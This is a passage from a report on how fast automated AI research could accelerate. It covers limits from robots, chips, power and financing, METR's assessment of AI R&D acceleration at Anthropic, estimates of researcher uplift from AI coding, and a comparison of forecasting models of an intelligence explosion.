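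Collecting demonstrations therefore looks like a modest delay for laboratory work. For the whole economy, the delay depends on how many robots companies have and how well a skill learned in one place works in another. In the simulated humanoid test, GPT-6.2 Astra needed only five practice attempts for the tasks it mastered, which suggests that simple skills may soon not require hundreds of demonstrations. Davidson expects a much better learning algorithm to have the same effect. He thinks such an algorithm would very likely carry over from virtual tasks to real ones.

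### What self-driving cars can tell us

Sceptics often cite self-driving cars as evidence that the physical world limits how fast AI can improve. Transformer summarises a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare the cars with DeepMind's AlphaZero. Both improve through repeated practice, but AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, while self-driving cars have taken decades. A game program can lose a million games without hurting anyone, but a car company has to limit how its vehicles practise on public roads, so it learns more slowly from each version.

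The usual reply is that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so the long delay may reflect inefficient learning algorithms. That figure leaves out the roughly 16 years the teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move. Still, the comparison shows that learning to drive doesn't inherently require as much practice as Waymo's cars needed. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could reach the same skill much sooner.

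Even with better learning, a self-driving car's makers still have to show that it's safe. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. A new system has to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before its makers can be 95% confident that it's at least as safe. A thousand cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would need six years. Twenty thousand cars would need less than four months, but it would be reckless to put that many unproven cars on the road, so a cautious company expands its fleet in stages. Rapid progress also makes safety harder to show, because evidence about last month's software may not apply to this month's. The system needs more proof than a new human driver does because a flaw in its software affects every car in the fleet.

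This argument applies well to robots in homes and hospitals, and to drugs, where mistakes hurt people and rare failures matter. It applies much less to research, because most laboratories can tolerate many failures. When GPT-5 filled a plate with sugar, for example, Ginkgo lost only that plate. Most laboratories can also test a procedure on water or cheap materials before using anything valuable. Work with dangerous viruses or explosive chemicals is an exception.

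Physical research therefore doesn't have to wait for robots that are safe enough to live with. A company could fill a closed building with automated equipment and keep people out, so that the machines' errors wouldn't injure anyone. For experiments as short as Ginkgo's, the pace would then depend mostly on how much equipment the company could buy or build.

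## Building chips, power supplies and robots

The assumption's fifth claim is that companies can build chips, power plants and robots fast enough to keep AI research accelerating when better software can't do so alone. This matters most if a software explosion stalls, for example because a company's training runs have become too small to benefit from better algorithms. The company's automated researchers would then lack the hardware to use all their ideas.

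The quickest way to get more chips is to take over existing ones. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If it had rented all the rest, its computing power would have grown seven- to tenfold. Companies already make smaller such deals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for one entire data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of another. Once a company has rented what others will give up, it has to wait for new chips.

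### From chip design to a running data centre

After engineers design a chip, a factory prints it on silicon wafers. The most advanced factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The finished chips go into a data centre, which needs land, permits, cooling and as much electricity as a small city.

| Step | Rough time | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new generation of chips | Two to three years | Design work and test chips |
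| Fit new technology into an existing factory and print a stock of chips | Many months | Adjusting the process and running wafers through it |
| Get the most advanced chipmaking machines | A year or more | A single supplier |
| Build a new chip factory | Two to four years | Clean rooms, then installing and tuning the machines |
| Build a very large data centre | Under two years | Construction, cooling and electrical equipment |
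| Get large gas turbines, transformers or a new grid connection | Often several years | Full order books and queues |
| Install delivered chips | Weeks to three months | Wiring and testing |

The data centre figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which uses satellite images and permits to track construction. The times for chip design, chipmaking machines and power equipment are rougher estimates, based on waits common around 2025. Data centre developers avoid some of the wait for power by choosing locations with spare capacity or burning gas on site.

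These times can overlap, because a company can order transformers while builders are still pouring concrete. But chip factories can't quickly change their output to meet a sudden need. If software progress stalled in January 2028, most of the chips arriving over the next two years would come from factories that companies had already decided to build. Automated engineers could shorten the design step first, and they could also increase the output of existing factories.

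### How fast the supply is growing

The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. This average makes the hardware bottleneck look mild partly because it includes an exceptional surge in 2023, when the computing power added each quarter grew at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI finds that the quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

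If additions keep growing at that pace, growth in the total will slow to match. Suppose the world has 10 units of computing power and adds 20 this year, so the total triples to 30. Next year it adds 50 and the total rises 2.7-fold, to 80. The year after, it adds 125 and the total rises 2.6-fold, to 205. A tenfold increase takes 23 months if the total grows 3.3-fold a year, and 30 months if it grows 2.5-fold.

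Annual growth in new computing power is roughly the growth in spending multiplied by the improvement in computing power per dollar. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives 2.2-fold growth, close to the measured rate. Returning to 3.3-fold growth would require spending to grow 2.5-fold a year, or chips to become almost twice as cost-effective every year.

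AI might be able to improve chip technology. Forethought estimates that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, a 32-fold gain. Automating only the thinking would bring a smaller gain, because hardware research also needs laboratories and trial production. Forethought thinks the current type of chip could improve about a hundredfold before engineers needed a fundamentally different one. Factories would still have to adopt each improvement and make the chips.

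A leading company's computing power can also grow faster than the world's for a while if the company takes a larger share of the total. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their amount every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% of the total within five years, and after that their computing power could grow little faster than the world's.

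### Spending can't outgrow the economy for long

Basil Halperin, an economist who studies AI and growth, points out that spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely. Judging by Epoch AI's figures, this limit seems fairly close. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubled every year, by 2032 it would exceed a quarter of today's world output, which is roughly the world's total investment. Fourfold growth in computing power would require spending to more than double each year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

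The money could run short earlier, because somebody has to lend it before the data centres earn anything. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost $50 billion, according to an estimate from Nvidia's chief executive cited by The Information. The article, which introduces a panel of executives from companies that rent out chips, calls capital the primary bottleneck, rather than chips.

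Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance probably won't be the immediate obstacle for the leading AI companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it can find backers much more easily than a smaller cloud company with few customers. But Anthropic is unusual, and lenders who will finance one company's growth may not finance a buildout several times larger.

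Even with flat budgets, companies would keep adding chips, each generation better than the last, so computing power would keep growing. But the exponential growth that has accompanied most recent AI progress would end, unless AI itself made the economy grow much faster.

### How weak loops can add up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the model, better AI raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Research in one field also helps research in others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers improve software.

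Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI companies and derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

software loop + training loop + research loop > 1

To get the strength of the software loop, multiply r by the two responses in the earlier condition for a software explosion. In the training loop, better AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data. In the research loop, the extra output pays for chips to run experiments and automated researchers, and the resulting discoveries improve AI.

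Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.6, so software progress alone would fizzle out. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in AI raises output by 0.5%, and that 1% more training compute and data improves AI by 0.6%. The training loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If 1% more computing power for research eventually improves AI by 0.4%, the research loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so progress accelerates even though each loop would be too weak alone. These numbers are invented, but they show why a sceptic has to argue that all three loops combined are too weak, not just the software loop.

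The sum assumes that purchases of chips and data grow in proportion to output. This is reasonable for a single company, where "output" means revenue, because a company with more revenue can outbid others for chips. But when the whole world spends more, some of the extra money may only raise the price of the same chips. This was already happening to some extent in early 2026, when the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI. High prices encourage chipmakers to expand, but new factories take years to build.

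The condition also doesn't determine how fast the process would be. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Growth can't literally become infinite if each cycle has a minimum length, as Ord showed for software, and here the cycle includes building factories. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a little automation outside software could matter a great deal than that growth would surge in year six. Bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, and much of the dispute is about whether it would.

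Growth models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. An Epoch AI article on parallel research argues that this assumption could fail with hundreds of millions of automated researchers, because there may not be enough separate useful tasks for them all. According to the article, automation would still probably cause a technological explosion, but it could come later.

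### Robots that build robots

The economic loop is strongest if machines can also do physical work, because a growing economy would then no longer run out of workers. This would lead to an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that make more robots. Forethought argues that twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones, as long as resources don't run short. If the robots also improved robot technology even slightly, each doubling would come faster than the last. Forethought gives the loop from robots to chip factories an 80% chance of accelerating by itself, compared with 50% for the software loop. The chance rises to 90% when the robot loop is combined with the software and chip technology loops. These estimates leave out regulation and conflict.

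*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates the fastest rate at which the US economy could make copies of itself if robots did all the work. It uses the government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. At that rate, physical output would double about once a year with 2017 production methods and no new technology. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months.

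The robots look affordable. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. Even if there is only enough useful work for 40 hours a week, it pays for itself in 25 weeks.

Construction delays slow this growth without stopping it. Let a be the growth rate if every new machine started work the moment someone ordered it, and L the delay in years. The actual growth rate g then satisfies

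g = a × e^(−gL)

If an economy would double every year without delays, it doubles every 1.6 years when new capacity takes one year to build, every two years when it takes two, and every 2.7 years when it takes four. Binder's more detailed calculation gives a doubling time of well under two years once it includes construction.

The objection about materials is harder to settle. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so Binder argues that even large cost increases would barely slow growth. If mining became ten times as expensive, it would take about a tenth of output. But new mines can take more than a decade to open, so supply could be slow even if materials are a small share of costs. The doubling rate also depends on every industry growing together, and a few months without one special metal could idle a lot of robots. Enough automated engineers might find substitutes quickly.

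Energy is a bigger concern at the start than in the long run. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and thinks an economy that gave up all fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. In his simulation of the transition from today's economy, however, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. The early years matter most for a fast takeoff, and that is when the economy has few robots and not enough machine tools to make them.

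*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines those early years. Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months from a tiny base. Production of industrial robot arms, at about 570,000 a year, was doubling every eight years. Building a new robot factory takes six to nine months at best in China and usually two years or more elsewhere, although a company can convert an American car plant in six to ten months.

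The scarcest parts for humanoid robots are high-precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast but weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if nobody else uses any. Denain and Rivière estimate that if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, companies could clearly be making humanoids at a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million robots working around the clock at human speed would do the work of about 42 million full-time employees, or roughly 1% of the world's workforce.

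Their estimate leaves out robots that build robots, which they expect to shorten the timeline after the first few waves of production. The help might be small at first. By their figures, about 40,000 construction workers could build enough factories to make 10 million humanoids a year, so a shortage of builders hardly limits production. Robots would help more once they were making gears and machine tools day and night.

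War production gives some idea of how much money and urgency can speed up manufacturing. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. The synthetic rubber industry grew even faster, but still took four years to build from almost nothing. Those programmes had no superintelligent planners, though governments could order car factories to make tanks.

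Even a successful industrial explosion might not make computing power grow much faster than it does now. If the economy doubled every year and spent a constant share of output on chips that became 30% more cost-effective a year, new computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year, which is about the current rate. Robots would therefore mainly let today's growth continue past the point where money and workers would otherwise run out. To shorten a hardware-driven takeoff from years to months, AI would have to make chips improve much faster.

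### Permits and public opposition

All these estimates assume that people will allow the construction. In 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel data centres in the United States. Neighbours commonly object to noise, water use and the effect on electricity bills, and an AI system can't resolve such disputes by thinking faster.

Binder argues that regulation will slow an industrial explosion but is very unlikely to stop it, because if one state or country refuses, construction moves to another, which becomes much richer. This is persuasive over decades, but a company in the middle of a software explosion may lose close to two years if it has to start again on a new site.

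The effect on the world's total is smaller. If opposition blocked a constant fifth of each year's new capacity, additions growing 2.5-fold a year would run only about three months behind schedule. To stop growth, opponents would have to block a larger share every year. That could happen, since each doubling of capacity puts data centres near more people, and most of the opposition so far has come before any large loss of jobs to AI.

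Construction might also move abroad. Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to play a larger part if an explosion depends on building factories, because they have strong industry and looser rules. China can already build a robot factory in well under a year, but it is far behind in computing power. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

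## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI companies already use AI for much of their own research, so if there were a severe bottleneck, their AI systems should be writing far more code without their models improving any faster than before. The best evidence on this comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access and free tokens.

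### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, but METR didn't ask to try them itself.

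Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team wasn't unanimous. A rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one wouldn't have surprised the team.

The public part of the case rests on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic keeps its own version. METR compared how quickly scores on this index rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025.

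| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The main figure means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So we can't determine from the index alone whether the acceleration was large or slight.

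METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors besides AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. It calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. For now AI mostly helps people do research. It can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

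*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR had good measurements of experiment compute or relied mainly on the opinions of the people it interviewed.

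Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

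Anthropic's own estimates are consistent with this. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below twofold, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The similarity is some evidence that METR didn't pick a convenient statistic, though both estimates rely on data from the same company.

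### Other explanations for the faster trend

OpenAI had a similar acceleration before AI agents were much use to researchers, which weakens the AI explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to climb the public index about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025.

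Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later. If AI assistance had also doubled the pace, we might expect some company to have sped up twice, reaching four times its original rate, but on the public index each of the two companies sped up only once.

METR's account is partly compatible with this, since it also gives non-AI factors a large role in late 2025. METR thinks AI then became the main cause during 2026. That could well have happened, but a graph with a single change of slope can't show it, because progress would look the same whether the first cause continued or a second replaced it. METR's reasons for its view are redacted.

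Part of the rise may also be a single jump. Anthropic introduced a more capable family of models, Mythos, in early 2026. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at about 1.6 to 1.7 times the old rate also fits well. METR's data on newer unreleased models count against a jump with no lasting change in the growth rate, but not against a jump with a smaller lasting change. dprkay tentatively suggests that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

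Hiring could matter too. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes, two mentioned it, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

AI may still have contributed to the research. Researchers told METR that they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. This is a plausible way for AI to speed up research, but it also means that more ideas now compete for the company's chips.

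### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The company warns in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

A July 2026 note by METR's Thomas Kwa works out what the figure implies about research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as thinking, running experiments and talking to colleagues. If they produce eight times as much code and the rest of their work stays the same, a standard formula gives

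research output = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Each exponent is the share of time that researchers originally spent on that kind of work. Kwa calls the result researcher uplift. An uplift of 2.8 means AI helps as much as making every researcher 2.8 times faster at everything.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work. Surprisingly, other values hardly change the answer.

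| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speedup per hour of coding that eightfold output implies | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If other work limits what researchers can do with extra code, they will shift time from coding to that work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding enormously faster. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend nearly all day coding, and a much smaller speedup per hour explains the same output.

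The calculation also gives some evidence about bottlenecks. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, since it would free only half of researchers' time. An eightfold increase rules that out, provided researchers write only code that helps their research. Kwa thinks the elasticity is probably at least 0.5, because lower values would mean that Anthropic's researchers spend hardly any time coding. But this elasticity describes how well one part of a researcher's job can replace another, so it doesn't show how well researchers can replace chips.

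The assumption about useful code is doubtful because AI systems write longer programs than people do for the same purpose. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, the real increase is 4.4-fold instead of eightfold. Kwa also accounts for the likelihood that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and estimates an uplift of between 1.8 and 2.1.

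People also write code they would never have bothered to write before. People at METR, for example, have built a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and have redone a project's whole statistical method for one check. Such work may be useful, but much less so per line than experiments researchers would have coded by hand. As in the studies of programmers outside AI companies, the amount of code grows faster than the results it is meant to produce.

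Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The estimate leaves out any help AI gives with the other half of researchers' work. If AI made researchers 1.3 times faster at that half, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

### How fast researchers feel

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In a company survey in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

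There are good reasons to be cautious about self-reported gains. In the trial from early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They had little experience with the tools, unlike Anthropic's staff, and the tools are far better now. But even a real gain in speed can bring a smaller gain in the value of the work, because some of the extra output may not be needed. Someone who can now make ten charts in the time one used to take may need only two. In a survey of engineers and researchers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

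In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests a stricter test. An uplift of four should mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up entirely and have its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, without tiring. He thought at the time that an uplift this large was very unlikely. Probably few of the people who voted for twelve had this test in mind.

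### Cotra's argument for a tenfold speedup

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's doubling concerns the models, and that the effect on researchers must be larger. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. The threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, while the company said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" it.

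Her argument starts from the two sources of effective compute. Training compute kept growing at its usual rate, so better algorithms must have supplied all of the acceleration. If each source used to provide half of the progress, a doubling overall means that algorithms improved three times as fast:

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of progress, they only had to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

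Next, she asks how much more labour it takes to make algorithmic discovery two to three times faster. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four- to ninefold.

Finally, she accounts for diminishing returns. A company that makes progress twice as fast also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so it needs more and more help to keep up the new pace. Her guess for the present is about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty either way.

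The last step can matter more than its place in the argument suggests. The earlier estimate was that OpenAI's research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while its algorithms improved at a roughly steady rate. On that estimate, for progress to run twice as fast, effort would have to double at once and then grow about tenfold a year (the square of 3.2). After six months, effort would be 3.6 times what it would otherwise have been. If all of that increase came from labour, with equal weights, labour would have to be 13 times higher by then, and 41 times higher after a full year. If progress has doubled, then either AI now helps enormously, or ideas get harder to find more slowly than this estimate implies, or something else has contributed.

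Cotra compares the effect to a "time warp bubble" in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, rather than to a company with ten times as many employees. Ten people can't do ten times as much useful work per hour as one, so hiring might never have sped Anthropic up this much.

### The bottleneck inside the argument

The tenfold speedup of labour is that high only because Cotra assumes a bottleneck, so it doesn't prove that bottlenecks don't matter. The table shows how much faster labour has to be under different assumptions, using the production function from earlier in the report with equal weights and no extra experiment compute.

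| Assumption about compute | Highest possible speedup of software progress | Labour needed for twofold progress | Labour needed for threefold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needs no compute | None | 2 | 3 |
| ρ = 0 | None | 4 | 9 |
| ρ = −0.2 | 32 | 4.5 | 12 |
| ρ = −0.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 42 |
| ρ = −1 | 2 | Unlimited | Impossible |

The tighter the bottleneck, the more AI must be helping for progress to have sped up at all. The same speedup could therefore mean that AI gives researchers modest help and they face few bottlenecks, or that AI helps them enormously but they lose most of the benefit waiting for experiments. The loop is weak in either case, because AI isn't yet very useful in the first and because even very useful AI doesn't speed up progress much in the second.

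An independent measure of labour would show which account is right. Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold one from the staff polls. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter is far below both. Some of the difference comes from timing, and some from his counting only coding. He also applies the doubling to research output alone, without separating out training compute, so in his version the doubling requires an uplift of only about 3.5. Even so, for both Cotra's and Kwa's estimates to be right, AI's help would have had to grow about fourfold in a few months, or else labour wasn't the only input that grew.

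### More chips for experiments

More research compute is the obvious candidate explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not an increase in the number of chips Anthropic gave to experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips when they suddenly have many more ideas to test.

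He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive and the company triples their compute to match. The extra labour multiplies progress by 1.83 and the extra compute by 1.64, which together triple it. Labour accounts for 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms, so that the two parts add up). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli's adjustment attributes 55% of that 80% to AI, which is 44% of the total. Research compute accounts for 36%, and the remaining 20% is the share METR attributed to other causes.

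So AI's share falls below half, though on these numbers it is still larger than compute's share. Cotra's estimate falls much further. With these exponents, labour alone would have to speed up about sevenfold to triple software progress. If compute grows in step with labour, labour has to speed up only threefold, which is not far from Kwa's estimate.

The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. A company short of chips may not want to take them from paying customers or its next training run to use for experiments. If labour tripled and research compute grew only 1.7-fold beyond its usual trend, AI's share would be about 57%. If research compute grew no faster than usual, the share would stay at 80%. Still, it would be strange for a company to let its researchers try far more ideas without giving them more chips.

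AI may also deserve credit for the extra compute, if the company bought or moved those chips only because AI had made them more useful. But this doesn't strengthen the case for a software explosion. A company that has tripled its research compute keeps those chips, but with a fixed stock it couldn't triple it again without taking chips from something else. Without more research compute, the same formula implies that the next tripling of labour would make software progress 1.8 times faster instead of three times faster.

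Freezing the stock of compute would also end the growth in training compute, which has continued throughout. If algorithms used to provide half of all progress and now improve three times as fast, Anthropic's overall pace would fall from 2 times the old pace to 1.5 times, even if research itself didn't slow down.

### What a doubling can rule out

A real doubling would be evidence against the most severe bottlenecks. If Anthropic's experiment compute had grown only at its usual rate, a threefold speedup in software progress would be impossible at ρ = −1. At ρ = −0.5, it would require a 42-fold speedup in labour, which is higher than even the estimates in the staff polls. Extra research compute weakens this test because it raises the maximum possible speedup.

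The test can't distinguish between the values of ρ that Forethought considers most likely. With ten times the labour and the same compute, software progress should run 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 2.8 times as fast if it is −0.2. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for overall progress is far too wide to tell these apart. With 10,000 times the labour, however, progress should run 100 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 15 times as fast if it is −0.2, so a company that matches either forecast today could still see a very different speed-up later.

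Fixed delays are just as hard to see at this stage. Suppose a company produces a new model every six months, and one of those months is a final training run and safety review that it can't shorten. To double its pace, it has to fit the other five months of work into two. That is demanding, but the fixed month wouldn't seem like the main problem. To go ten times as fast, it would need a new model every 18 days, which is impossible if the final step alone takes a month. The company would have to get much more out of each model instead.

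The index also covers only tasks with clear answers, where AI systems learn best and where a narrow acceleration would appear first. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get most of the questions right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models. A year without improvement in research taste would have little effect on scores like these.

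A record of research compute over time would help more than another benchmark because it would directly test Tadepalli's assumption. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed regular reporting on how it allocates its compute. If its research compute turns out to have grown no faster than usual while progress doubled, the case for a software explosion will be much stronger.

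## How forecasters weigh the bottlenecks

AI companies haven't published figures showing how far research compute, data or checking holds them back, so forecasters rely on estimates and guesses. They also choose which bottlenecks to quantify, and that choice explains much of their disagreement.

The oldest of the main models is Tom Davidson's 2023 "compute-centric" model, which covers both hardware and software. Davidson and Houlden (2025) left out hardware and modelled software in more detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published its *AI Futures Model* in 2025. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into their condition for acceleration. A month later, Tadepalli (2026) ran simulations with a related model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

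| Model | Bottlenecks with a number | Held fixed or left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Computing power, spending on it, hardware research, tasks AI can't yet do | Data | Median date for human-level AI moves from 2053 to 2043 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Experiment compute, diminishing returns, an upper limit on software | Growth in compute, human reviews | About 60% chance of fitting three years of progress into one |
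| AI Futures Project | Experiment compute, coding labour, research taste | Data about work outside AI research | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (November 2026 version) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Total research effort, response of capabilities to better algorithms | Research taste; money and data appear in the theory but not in the calibration | Loop too weak for now |
| Tadepalli | Tasks only humans can do, supply of automated researchers | Experiment compute and training compute | Explosion in 49% of simulations |

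None of the five has a separate term for the time it takes to check a result or run a physical experiment.

### Davidson's two models

Davidson's 2023 model added feedback from AI to AI research to Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this brought the median date forward by ten years, to 2043, which already feels late to the blog's author. The lack of this feedback can't explain why Bio Anchors was too slow, because AI had barely begun to speed up AI research. Errors about ordinary inputs can put a forecast off by a decade before any of the bottlenecks in this debate take effect.

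Davidson and Houlden start their simulation later, when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that each think 30 times faster. That is 900 times as much labour, with the same chips. They then choose ranges for three quantities:

- Software progress at first runs 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, after an adjustment for fixed experiment compute, lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
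- Software can become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before it reaches its limits.

The first range rests mainly on researchers' guesses. Five researchers gave estimates from twofold to twentyfold for how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress overall. Davidson and Houlden admit that the last range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

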